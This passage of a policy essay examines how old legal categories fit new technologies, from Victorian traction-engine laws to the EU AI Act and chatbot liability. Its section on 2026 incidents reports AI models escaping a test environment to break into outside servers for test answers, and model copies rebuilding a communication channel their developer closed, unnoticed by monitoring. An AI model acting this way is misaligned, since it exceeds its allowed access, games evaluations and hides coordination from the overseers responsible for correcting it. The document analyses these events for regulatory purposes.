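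This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, the algorithms learned to deter each other from trading aggressively. If the price suggested that one of them had done so, the others traded aggressively too for a while, which made the original move unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was a flaw in how the algorithms learned. An algorithm that traded aggressively and had bad luck rated that strategy as poor and stopped trying it, even if it was good on average. Since all the algorithms made this mistake, they all traded cautiously, which was profitable for the group.

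In both cases prices reflected the traders' information less well, and other investors paid more to trade. The simulation used a few simple algorithms and very long training, so it does not show that real firms are doing this. Real markets have more competitors, and people adjust or replace programs that seem to trade too cautiously.

If it did happen, existing law would be hard to apply. American antitrust law generally treats high prices as a conspiracy only if there was an agreement, and the law on market manipulation usually requires intent. Azzutti, in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, distinguishes manipulation that people carry out with the help of AI from a kind that depends on the AI system itself, where human intent may be hard to find. Testing each algorithm alone would not help much, because the behaviour appears only when several learn in the same market. A regulator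 could test them together in a simulation, but it would need access to the firms' programs, and the fight over source code suggests that firms would probably resist.

### The rules in 2026

Azzutti compares MiFID II with the EU AI Act and finds that the AI Act's duties on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight are more detailed. But the AI Act does not list trading among its high-risk uses, so those duties do not apply to a trading system just because it uses AI. Azzutti would extend a similar approach to trading and rank systems by their methods, abilities and importance. That would improve on the current checks within each firm, but it would not be enough to deal with collusion or a crash, because a system's risk also depends on what other traders are using.

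In the United States, the SEC proposed in June 2026 to rescind the order-protection rule, including the one-second allowance, and took comments until August. It argues that exchanges are now so fast and well connected that brokers can find the best price without the rule. The number of exchanges trading these stocks rose from eight in 2005 to 17 by 2026. Critics say this is partly because the rule forces brokers to pay attention to all of them. More than half of trading now regularly takes place away from exchanges. Paul Atkins, one of two commissioners who dissented from the rule in 2005, chaired the SEC when it began hearings on the subject in 2025.

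The rule protects an exchange's orders only if others can trade on its prices immediately. Without the rule, an exchange could more easily experiment with auctions, but it might not want to, because exchanges earn a lot of money by selling fast connections and data to the firms competing on speed.

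## Whether the cases show a general pattern

Lawyers remember the telephone case, the surveying disputes and the flash crash because somebody sued or something went wrong. Hardly anyone has written about the ballpoint pen, which came under the existing law on signing contracts. Cases remembered because the old rules failed can show how such rules fail, but not how often.

If historians write about failures more often than successes, the known cases could greatly overstate how often this approach fails. Suppose regulators put 100 new technologies under old rules and ten of these decisions turn out badly. If historians write about eight of the failures and only four of the 90 successes, a reader would conclude that the approach fails two-thirds of the time, when it fails a tenth of the time.

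People who draw lessons for AI from history often rely on selected cases. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, compares California's SB 1047 with old laws on steamboats, food, drugs and road locomotives. Lindsey chose some of these laws because they failed to prevent harm and the last because it may have caused harm, so the comparison could not include a successful law. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues from other selected cases that governments should regulate a technology's effects. It says that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches. But in 1893 Congress protected railway workers by requiring particular equipment, namely automatic couplers and power brakes.

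### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a list made before anyone knew how the technologies would turn out, such as every kind of machine in the catalogue of London's International Exhibition of 1862. For each machine, researchers would find its first legal classification and record what people had predicted in writing by that date. They would have to include wrong predictions, since officials at the time couldn't tell which ones to believe.

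They would then compare the old rule with what would have replaced it, usually no rule or a bill the legislature nearly passed, rather than with the ideal statute a scholar could write a century later.

Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be especially hard for general-purpose technologies. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted only 24 in all of history, starting with the domestication of plants, and most appeared long before there were regulators who could have misclassified them. A longer list would consist mostly of products with narrow uses, such as can openers, and would therefore overstate how well old rules work for a technology like electricity.

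The result would also depend on what counts as a case. Britain's Factory Act of 1878 applied to workplaces that used steam, water or other mechanical power, so its rules on fencing dangerous machinery also covered machines with electric motors. Those rules didn't protect anyone from electric shocks, and the government added electrical regulations for factories in 1908. When people discuss how Britain regulated electricity, they discuss the Electric Lighting Act, and few mention the factory rules because those worked fairly well.

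### Electricity as lighting

Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in 1882. Gordon points out in *The State and Electrical Distribution*, an early attack on the Act, that the bill's full title referred to electricity "for Lighting and other purposes". Parliament therefore knew that electricity had other uses, but it borrowed its rules from those for businesses that dug up streets. In the Lords debate in Hansard, the bill's supporters cited the Tramways Act as a precedent for letting councils buy out private suppliers, and compared the customer's right to choose a lamp with the practice for gas.

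A company that wanted to lay electricity mains under the streets needed a licence or an order for a defined area, which usually set a maximum price. After 21 years the local council could buy the business for the value of its equipment, paying nothing for future profits. By 1886 only one authorised company had begun to supply electricity. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888, and investors quickly founded many new companies.

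That sequence suggests the Act was at fault, and many historians have blamed it. *The False Start*, a study of British electrification from 1880 to 1888, puts most of the blame on a financial scandal. Investors put £2.2 million in cash into 39 electrical ventures in 1882, about half of it into Anglo-American Brush and the firms that had bought rights to its lighting system. In August, Brush's directors paid the cash it had collected from those firms to its shareholders as a special dividend. In December, they demanded money back from many of the same shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The shares collapsed, and for years hardly any electrical company could raise money. The economist Ian Byatt gave the simpler explanation that British gas was cheap.

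These causes are hard to separate because Parliament passed the Act in the same month that Brush paid its dividend. Companies could also avoid the Act by hanging wires over roofs, as one in Liverpool did successfully from 1883. *The False Start* adds that the fear of a forced sale was exaggerated, because 14 private suppliers that councils later bought had earned their investors an average of 11.1% a year. But this average also has a selection problem, since it leaves out the companies that failed and those that nobody founded because the terms looked so bad.

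The Act's effect on wider power supply is clearer. A generator that costs £4 a day to own costs £1 an hour if it lights lamps for four hours every evening. Using it to drive trams for another four hours halves the hourly cost. American and German engineering firms therefore looked for customers who would use electricity during the day. In Britain, the law divided supply into areas suited to lighting a town, and councils guarded their boundaries. The historian Thomas Hughes found that Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers around the time of the First World War, using ten frequencies. Parliament did not create a national grid until the 1920s.

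Town-sized areas were reasonable in 1882, when Edison's stations could supply customers only within about a mile. They were much less reasonable by 1891, when German engineers sent power 175 kilometres from Lauffen to Frankfurt. Parliament's worse mistake was keeping the boundaries for another three decades, by which time many councils owned power stations and had a reason to defend those boundaries.

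### The man with the red flag

The Locomotive Acts are famous for making a man with a red flag walk in front of every car. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, has published two explanations of this rule. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) says that legislators gave engines the rules they would have liked to impose on horse-drawn carriages, whose horses could bolt. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) presents the flag as a classic case of precaution towards something new, though it also says that officials had runaway horses in mind.

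Parliament passed the flag rule in 1865, twenty years before there were petrol cars. The rule was meant for traction engines, steam-powered machines of up to 14 tons that hauled heavy loads and pulled ploughs. Under an Act of 1861, these engines could travel at ten miles an hour in the country and five in towns, but the Home Secretary could restrict them wherever local people showed they were dangerous. Agnew, who has studied the campaign against these orders, describes how they increasingly kept farm engines off the roads by day, even when a ploughing engine only needed to get from one field to the next.

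The 1865 bill was supposed to solve this problem. The Earl of Hardwicke, who introduced it in the Lords, said that the orders had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable form of traction, according to Hansard. The bill replaced the Home Secretary's power to issue such orders with fixed rules. Each engine needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit fell to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and the driver had to stop whenever anybody with a horse signalled.

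These rules seem to have been a compromise between farmers who needed engines by day and people who worried about their horses and roads. They did not come from the rules for horse traffic, since carriages had no numerical speed limit and nobody had to walk in front of them. Panic doesn't explain them well either. One MP used the word, but Hansard shows members arguing from several years of experience. The Home Secretary mentioned fatal accidents, while the member for Rochester said that engines had used its narrow streets for seven years without one. Another MP tried to stop the bill because it was too generous to the engines. The compromise was not a very good one, and at least five towns and cities soon restricted engines to the night or early morning again.

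Traction engines did spread under these rules. In 1877, according to Hansard, the MP proposing a new law said that their numbers had grown faster in the past five years than ever before. He also called the flag useless and said that it frightened horses. Parliament dropped the flag requirement the next year, according to Motor Sport's *Red flag*. The rules that a minister read to the Commons in 1883, also recorded in Hansard, required somebody to walk 20 yards ahead but did not mention a flag. The national rules had therefore stopped requiring a flag before the first petrol cars appeared.

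The old-product framing came later, with the traction engine as the old product. The 1865 Act covered any road vehicle that ran on "Steam or any other than Animal Power", and a government spokesman told the Lords that courts had applied it even to a powered tricycle (Hansard). In 1895 the minister responsible said that an Act aimed mainly at traction engines had "practically prohibited" the kind of light motor carriage already in use in Paris (Hansard). In January 1896, magistrates in Kent convicted the car dealer Walter Arnold of several offences, including speeding. His lawyer argued that the Act could not apply to a machine that did not exist in 1865, according to IET's *The not quite so fast and the furious*. The argument failed, as much the same argument from the telephone company had in 1880.

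A new Act, in force from November 1896, exempted light vehicles and let them go at up to 14 miles an hour. Very few cars had reached Britain before 1895, so the earlier Acts delayed their use by perhaps two years, not thirty. They may have done more damage to light steam carriages, which one MP was already hoping to see in 1877. People often say that by 1896 the Acts had kept Britain from developing a car industry. Lindsey repeats this but says proving it is beyond the article's scope. But the United States had no such national law, and its car industry also trailed France's until the early 1900s.

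### Biotechnology and the existing agencies

The main counterexample is American biotechnology. In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing laws were largely adequate for genetically engineered organisms. It assigned each product to the agency that already regulated products of that kind. Officials deliberately chose to treat the new products like existing ones, after first looking for gaps in the existing laws.

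For maize that makes its own insecticide, for example, the Department of Agriculture asked whether the plant could become a pest or spread one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the insecticide in the plant just as it did insecticides that farmers spray. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for whether the maize was safe to eat, but companies could choose whether to consult it.

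Many people call this a success. Companies did not have to wait for a new law or a new agency, and engineered varieties now make up more than 90% of American maize, cotton and soybeans. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies reviewed the research and found no good evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. The safety record is serious evidence of success, though adoption alone would prove little, since farmers also adopt things that harm other people.

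Critics point out that some of the old categories fitted only by luck. The Department of Agriculture could regulate most early engineered crops under its authority over plant pests because scientists had used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert the new genes. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to tolerate weedkiller, because the company had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no material from pests. The method of insertion makes little difference to the risk from such a plant.

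The FDA reviewed a fast-growing salmon as if its added DNA were an animal drug. The company began the process in 1995 and got approval in 2015. Despite this long review, a federal court found in 2020 that the agency had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and bred in the wild. Many critics cared most about this danger, which animal drugs do not normally pose because they do not reproduce.

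Weeds and insects are a better comparison, because they posed the same problem under the same framework. If farmers everywhere use one poison, the few pests that survive it will multiply. For maize that makes its own insecticide, the EPA required farmers to plant some ordinary maize nearby, so that any resistant insects would mostly breed with non-resistant ones. The EPA could require this because the maize contained a pesticide. For crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, no agency initially required anything similar. These crops contained no pesticide, and glyphosate was already on the market. Resistant weeds became a serious problem for American farmers.

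It is less clear that officials should have foreseen this. Australian researchers reported a resistant ryegrass in 1996, the year American farmers first planted these soybeans. But in 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold both the seeds and the weedkiller, argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance easily. They had an interest in saying so, though some independent scientists agreed. Unsure officials could still have asked for the precaution the EPA already required for insects.

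### Laws for technologies that did not need them

Legislators can also make the opposite mistake and write a special law for a technology that existing law could have handled. Congress came close in 1977, when it considered more than a dozen bills on gene-splicing research, which many scientists then thought might create dangerous new germs. None passed. The National Institutes of Health had its own safety guidelines for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them in 1978 as the fears faded. Congress would probably have taken much longer to change a statute.

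The European Community did write a special law, a 1990 directive that covered organisms based on how scientists had made them. Plants that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals were exempt, but in 2018 the EU's highest court held that plants made with newer, more precise gene-editing methods were not. European farmers have grown hardly any engineered crops apart from one kind of maize, mostly in Spain. The law is only part of the reason, because European shoppers turned against engineered food in the late 1990s, after mad cow disease had damaged their trust in food regulators, and they might have avoided it under American rules too.

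Special laws can also become outdated. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which made companies put copy controls in digital audio recorders and pay royalties on them. The law was mostly a response to digital audio tape, which few consumers bought. Portable MP3 players arrived a few years later, and an appeals court held that the Act did not cover one of the first because the device copied music from a computer.

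It can be hard to tell whether a special law was unnecessary or worked without attracting notice. In 1984 Congress created a new kind of intellectual property for the layouts of computer chips, and courts have decided only a handful of cases under it. Copying layouts may have stopped being worthwhile, or the law may have deterred it. Nobody has much reason to repeal a law that hardly anyone uses, so unnecessary special laws probably attract even less attention than failures of old rules.

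The Locomotive Act was itself a special law for a new technology, but thirty years later it did not fit cars. A legislature that creates a new category therefore avoids the problem only until the next invention.

### When the old category seems to work

These cases support only a tentative answer, since there are few of them and most drew attention because of how they turned out. Existing categories seem to work best when the new technology does harm through a product that a regulator already examines and the regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, as in the EPA's treatment of insect-resistant maize. They seem to work badly when the harm comes from many people using a technology at once, as with resistant weeds or the crash of 2010, because an inspector who looks at one product or one firm will not see it.

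The old categories also seem to last too long when the old rule decides who may do business. The Post Office's telephone monopoly, the councils' electricity areas and the surveyors' licences all gave their holders a reason to defend the category after it had stopped making sense. This pattern looks strong, but selection bias could explain some of it. Companies fighting a monopoly hire lawyers and leave court records, while a licensing board that adapted without a fight would leave historians very little to find.

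The cases give only limited support to Kim's view that officials reason badly when they first classify a technology. The electricity boundaries made sense in 1882, and the rules for traction engines were at least a response to real accidents. In both cases Parliament did worse later, when it left the rules in place after the technology had changed. By then it could see that they did not fit without having to predict anything.

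## The EU AI Act as product safety law

The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a product safety law, modelled on the rules for machinery, lifts and toys. Legislators saw that this approach suited general-purpose models poorly, and they added a separate chapter on them before the Act passed in 2024.

Under EU product law, a toymaker decides what a toy is for and what ages it suits. It checks the toy against the safety requirements, attaches the CE mark and can then sell it in every member state. The EU had a legal reason to treat AI in a similar way. It has no general power to regulate technology, so the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that businesses can trade across borders. That legal basis favoured rules about what companies may sell, though it did not require product safety law, since the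 EU's rules for online platforms also rest on it.

### From a stated purpose to the market

The provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, specifies the system's intended purpose in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The system's risk class depends largely on this purpose. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and treats some other uses as high-risk. High-risk systems include safety components of products that already need an outside inspection, such as some medical devices, and systems for listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. Providers of chatbots mostly just have to make clear that users are dealing with an AI, and providers of most other systems have no special duties.

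The provider of a high-risk system carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, record-keeping and human oversight. The duties take effect when the provider places the system on the market (first supplies it in the EU) or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.

Suppose a company in Lyon sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company advertises it as a recruitment tool, which puts it on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A listed system can avoid the high-risk class if it does only a minor task, such as sorting files. That exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as this one does when it scores applicants. The company has to check its training data for bias, document how the program works, test its accuracy and let recruiters overrule it. It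 can do the conformity assessment for a hiring tool itself, without an independent inspector. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database. Once the program is on sale, the company has to monitor it and report serious incidents. Employers who buy it must have somebody oversee it and must tell applicants that they use it.

These steps suit the program fairly well. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that a system built for one task gives evaluators a clear target, a limited range of inputs, and reproducible results. An inspector could run the program on 1,000 old applications and compare its rankings with what happened to the applicants. The old decisions may have been biased, but the inspector would still know what to test.

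Suppose an employer pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best. A qualified applicant faces much the same risk of an unfair rejection. But the chatbot's provider never offered it as a recruitment tool, and its terms may forbid that use, so the chatbot was not high-risk when it reached the market.

Under the Act, a business that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider, and this rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. An employer that repurposes a chatbot this way would then have to document and assess a system whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot's original provider has to help with information and technical access unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so it can avoid much of the burden by adding a sentence to its terms.

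This is an odd way to assign the work. If an assessment costs €50,000, a vendor with 500 customers spends €100 per customer. If 500 employers each assess the same chatbot, they spend €25 million in total and probably learn less, because none of them can examine the model. Most employers would presumably skip the assessment. A lawyer could also argue that an employer who pastes CVs into a chatbot has ignored its intended purpose without changing it. Such use would also be harder for an inspector to find, because the Lyon company's program is in the EU database but no database lists what a personnel manager types into a chatbot.

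### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified systems largely by purpose, and a model that can write poems, computer code and rejection letters has no particular purpose to classify. The drafters were mostly thinking of systems like the CV program. Anyone who put a more general model to a high-risk use could take on the duties.

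The drafters could have foreseen the difficulty, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many different tasks, ten months earlier. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among member states, suggested an article on general-purpose systems, mainly to keep them outside the Act until somebody gave them a regulated purpose. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the member states changed direction and agreed on a position that would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk tasks.

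In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers. The negotiators compromised in December on light duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

### The duties and the threshold

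The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and give information to companies that build on their models since 2 August 2025. That information would help the Lyon company if it had bought its language model from somebody else.

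Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU.

The Act presumes that a model has the abilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, a tenth of California's threshold. By the usual estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would pass that mark after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the class after considering its abilities and how many people use it, so the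 Act could cover a small model that matches much larger ones if someone notices what it can do.

Wang and her co-authors think rules for general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A model's many uses have little in common except technical properties such as compute, which is a poor guide to most of the harms. They would regulate uses and effects instead. Their objection is strong for hiring but weaker for an ability such as breaking into computers, which is dangerous in a model sold for almost any purpose.

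In 2025 the Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code and that most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta did not. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the law, while other companies must show this another way. Technical standards play a similar role for toys and lifts, where the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows them has met the requirements.

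The chapter's duties do not depend on what the provider says the model is for, so it drops the feature of product law that fits AI worst. It still differs from the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, because its duties concern particular models and apply only if a model reaches the market. That condition works better for a toy, which can't hurt a child while it is still a prototype in the factory, than for an AI model.

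### Models that stay inside the company

AI developers often use a model long before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and a developer might keep its best model for its own research indefinitely. California's SB 53 mentions internal use explicitly, but the AI Act does not. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act applies to internal use anyway.

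Pistillo, who works at the safety research group Apollo Research, argues that the Act's rules on systems could bring an unreleased general-purpose model under the Act, even though the obvious reading is that it covers only companies that place such models on the market. Suppose a developer's Paris office builds an unreleased model into a coding assistant for its own engineers. The assistant is a system, and the developer has arguably put it into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The unreleased model would then come under the Act.

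A developer could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the Act's recitals also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Much of the most advanced research also happens in California, and use there is hard to describe as use in the EU.

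The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow because the Act treats research aimed at products separately, and because a general model that helps engineers build the next commercial one has more than a scientific purpose. This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies heavily on recitals, which a court can use to interpret an article but not to override it. The question will probably stay unsettled until a court rules on it.

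Academic researchers have the opposite complaint. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exceptions often don't fit how people do AI research, and it looks for ways to reduce the burden. An exemption wide enough to reassure a university could also cover the most powerful unreleased models, unless it depends on what a model can do as well as why somebody is using it.

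The code of practice goes further than the Act's wording on internal use. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to describe how they have used a model to develop or oversee others. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. These commitments are sensible, but they may not help with a model that its developer never intends to release, because the Act may not cover it.

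### The escapes of 2026

According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

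The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market or in service. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that this leaves no clear channel for reporting such a breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. Developers must report serious incidents involving models on the market, but they do their most demanding tests before release. Küsters notes that in aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones. OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but a company that disagreed about its duties might not have.

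The Commission thinks it can still act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official thought the Act became enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act clearly does not apply to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if it escapes during development.

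Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better than the Commission's. To place something on the market or put it into service, a company has to supply it to somebody, even if only to itself, and OpenAI did not supply its test model to Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this does not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is accidental.

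The Commission has other arguments that depend less on treating the escape as a sale. Pistillo notes that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk also covers the development of a model that later reaches the market. If OpenAI released the escaped model, the Commission could ask whether the company's safeguards during testing had been adequate. Faegre Drinker also identifies one of the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes only the other as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it broke into Hugging Face, an exemption for testing before release would be hard to apply to it.

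A broad interpretation would have a drawback too. The public knows about these incidents largely because the two companies chose to publish them. If every test that goes wrong could lead to a fine, companies might disclose less or avoid the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. A duty to report escapes, with penalties mainly for hiding them or for careless containment, would avoid some of this problem, but the Act does not clearly impose one for unreleased models.

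The Commission has been able to investigate model developers, order corrections and impose fines only since 2 August 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The maximum fine under the rules on models is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission first used these powers later in August, to ask leading developers about security, safety and copyright. By mid-October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

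Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

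European politicians disagree about whether the Act's existing text is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, says it is. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law. He said that one of them, Axel Voss, also thinks the Commission is enforcing the Act too weakly. Some of these members want new liability rules, which would let victims claim compensation without first settling whether the model was on the market.

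### Agents and combined effects

The Act has no separate category for agents, and the idea of an intended purpose fits them poorly even when they are used in the setting they were sold for. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to clear an inbox that contains 300 job applications. The agent forwards 20 to a colleague and sends rejections to the other 280. It has done much the same work as the Lyon company's program. But its provider sold it as an office assistant, and the manager never asked it to recruit anybody, so it is hard to say who gave it a high-risk purpose.

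A rule could instead depend on what a provider can foresee, and the Act now includes one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it to ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by advertising its image editor for holiday photographs.

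That approach would be harder to extend to hiring. A provider can block images that its system should never produce, but ranking CVs is legal and often useful. If foreseeable use were enough to make a chatbot high-risk, its provider would have to certify it for hiring, education, credit and many other uses, or block them all. For safety components, by contrast, the same amendment relies on the purpose set by the provider. An AI system in a machine or a lift now has a safety function only if that purpose includes preventing or reducing danger.

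The amendment did simplify supervision of some agents. The AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, with exceptions for some sectors. One authority can therefore examine both the model and the agent. If another company builds the agent, a national authority will usually supervise it while the AI Office supervises the model.

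Neither authority has an easy way to see what happens when many systems act together. In the Hugging Face breach, according to Küsters, many copies of the model had shared their discoveries with one another. OpenAI closed the channel they were using, but a copy that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring missed this, and staff discovered it roughly two months later because of an unrelated outage. Testing a single copy would probably not have revealed the problem. The code of practice calls for signatories to consider whether their models might collude with other AI systems, but a developer can't easily test its model together with a competitor's.

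Systems can also do combined harm without communicating. Suppose ten employers use hiring tools that each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If the tools err independently, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in ten billion, but if they rely on the same model and make identical mistakes, all ten will reject one in ten. Each tool could have the same error rate and pass the same conformity assessment in both cases. The provider of a model with systemic risk might have to consider this effect, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, but the sellers of the ten tools would have little reason to compare their tools' mistakes.

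### The delay to the high-risk rules

The general-purpose chapter is now enforceable, but most of the rules for the CV program are not. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide with the same name as the amendment, reports a delay of 16 months for the listed uses, including hiring, and 12 months for AI in products such as medical devices. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

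The EU's explanation suggests that product law can be slow to apply to AI even though it already exists. Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies and procedures for checking systems. Without standards, a company has to work out for itself what counts as enough human oversight or accuracy. People who write standards for lifts can draw on more than a century of accidents, but nobody has comparable experience with programs that rank job applicants.

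### The defence of product law

A defender can reply that a late standard is better than a new institution that nobody has designed yet. EU countries already have market surveillance authorities that can order unsafe products off the market, and independent bodies that inspect medical devices. A hospital program that reads X-rays already has to satisfy the medical device rules, so it makes sense to check its AI at the same time. The 2026 amendment lets inspection bodies apply once to work under both sets of rules. It also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. Treating AI as part of a familiar product seems right in such cases.

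Product law also covers ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring, that frontier laws miss. Once the rules apply, the Lyon company will have to test its program before selling it. The Commission can add new high-risk uses without a new Act, but only within the eight areas on the list.

The Act's history is the best part of the defence. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but the EU added them less than three years later, before the Act became law. British legislation took 71 years after the 1880 ruling to separate the telephone from the telegraph. Kim's warning about mistaking new technologies for old ones applies quite well to the 2021 proposal but much less to the final Act.

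Timing helped, though, because ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still under negotiation. If the EU had passed the original text in 2022, it would have had to reopen a finished law. It can do that quickly when it wants to. The 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, but its most urgent part was a postponement, which is easier to agree on than a new duty for powerful companies. The legislators who added the chapter on models also kept the exemption for testing before release. Küsters suggests that the Commission could use guidance or the code of practice to clarify how developers should report incidents during such tests. That would be faster than another amendment, but guidance cannot narrow an exemption in the Act itself.

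## Liability law and rules for particular uses of AI

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply before anyone is hurt. Liability law applies when an injured person sues, and the claim need not depend on what the provider said its system was for. The kind of claim matters, however, and someone hurt by a chatbot usually has more legal options if the court treats it as a product.

### A chatbot as a product

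People who sue over a service generally have to prove that the provider was careless, while those who sue over a product can claim that its design was defective or that the maker failed to warn them of a danger. In many American states, they can win a design claim without proving carelessness, which is called strict liability. Suppose a company spends months testing a chatbot and reasonably concludes that it will refer suicidal users to a helpline, but it often fails to do so in very long conversations. The testing would help the company in a negligence case, but much less under strict liability, where the court asks whether the chatbot was more dangerous than users would expect or whether a safer design was practical. The two standards still overlap, because a careful company would usually have adopted a practical safer design.

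In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Character.AI replied that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces this approach to earlier lawsuits over social media.

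In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. This objection is strong against claims about the chatbot's replies, since a chatbot delivers mostly words, but weaker against claims about age checks, which a company can add without changing a reply. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring age checks online, but a month after the Character AI ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

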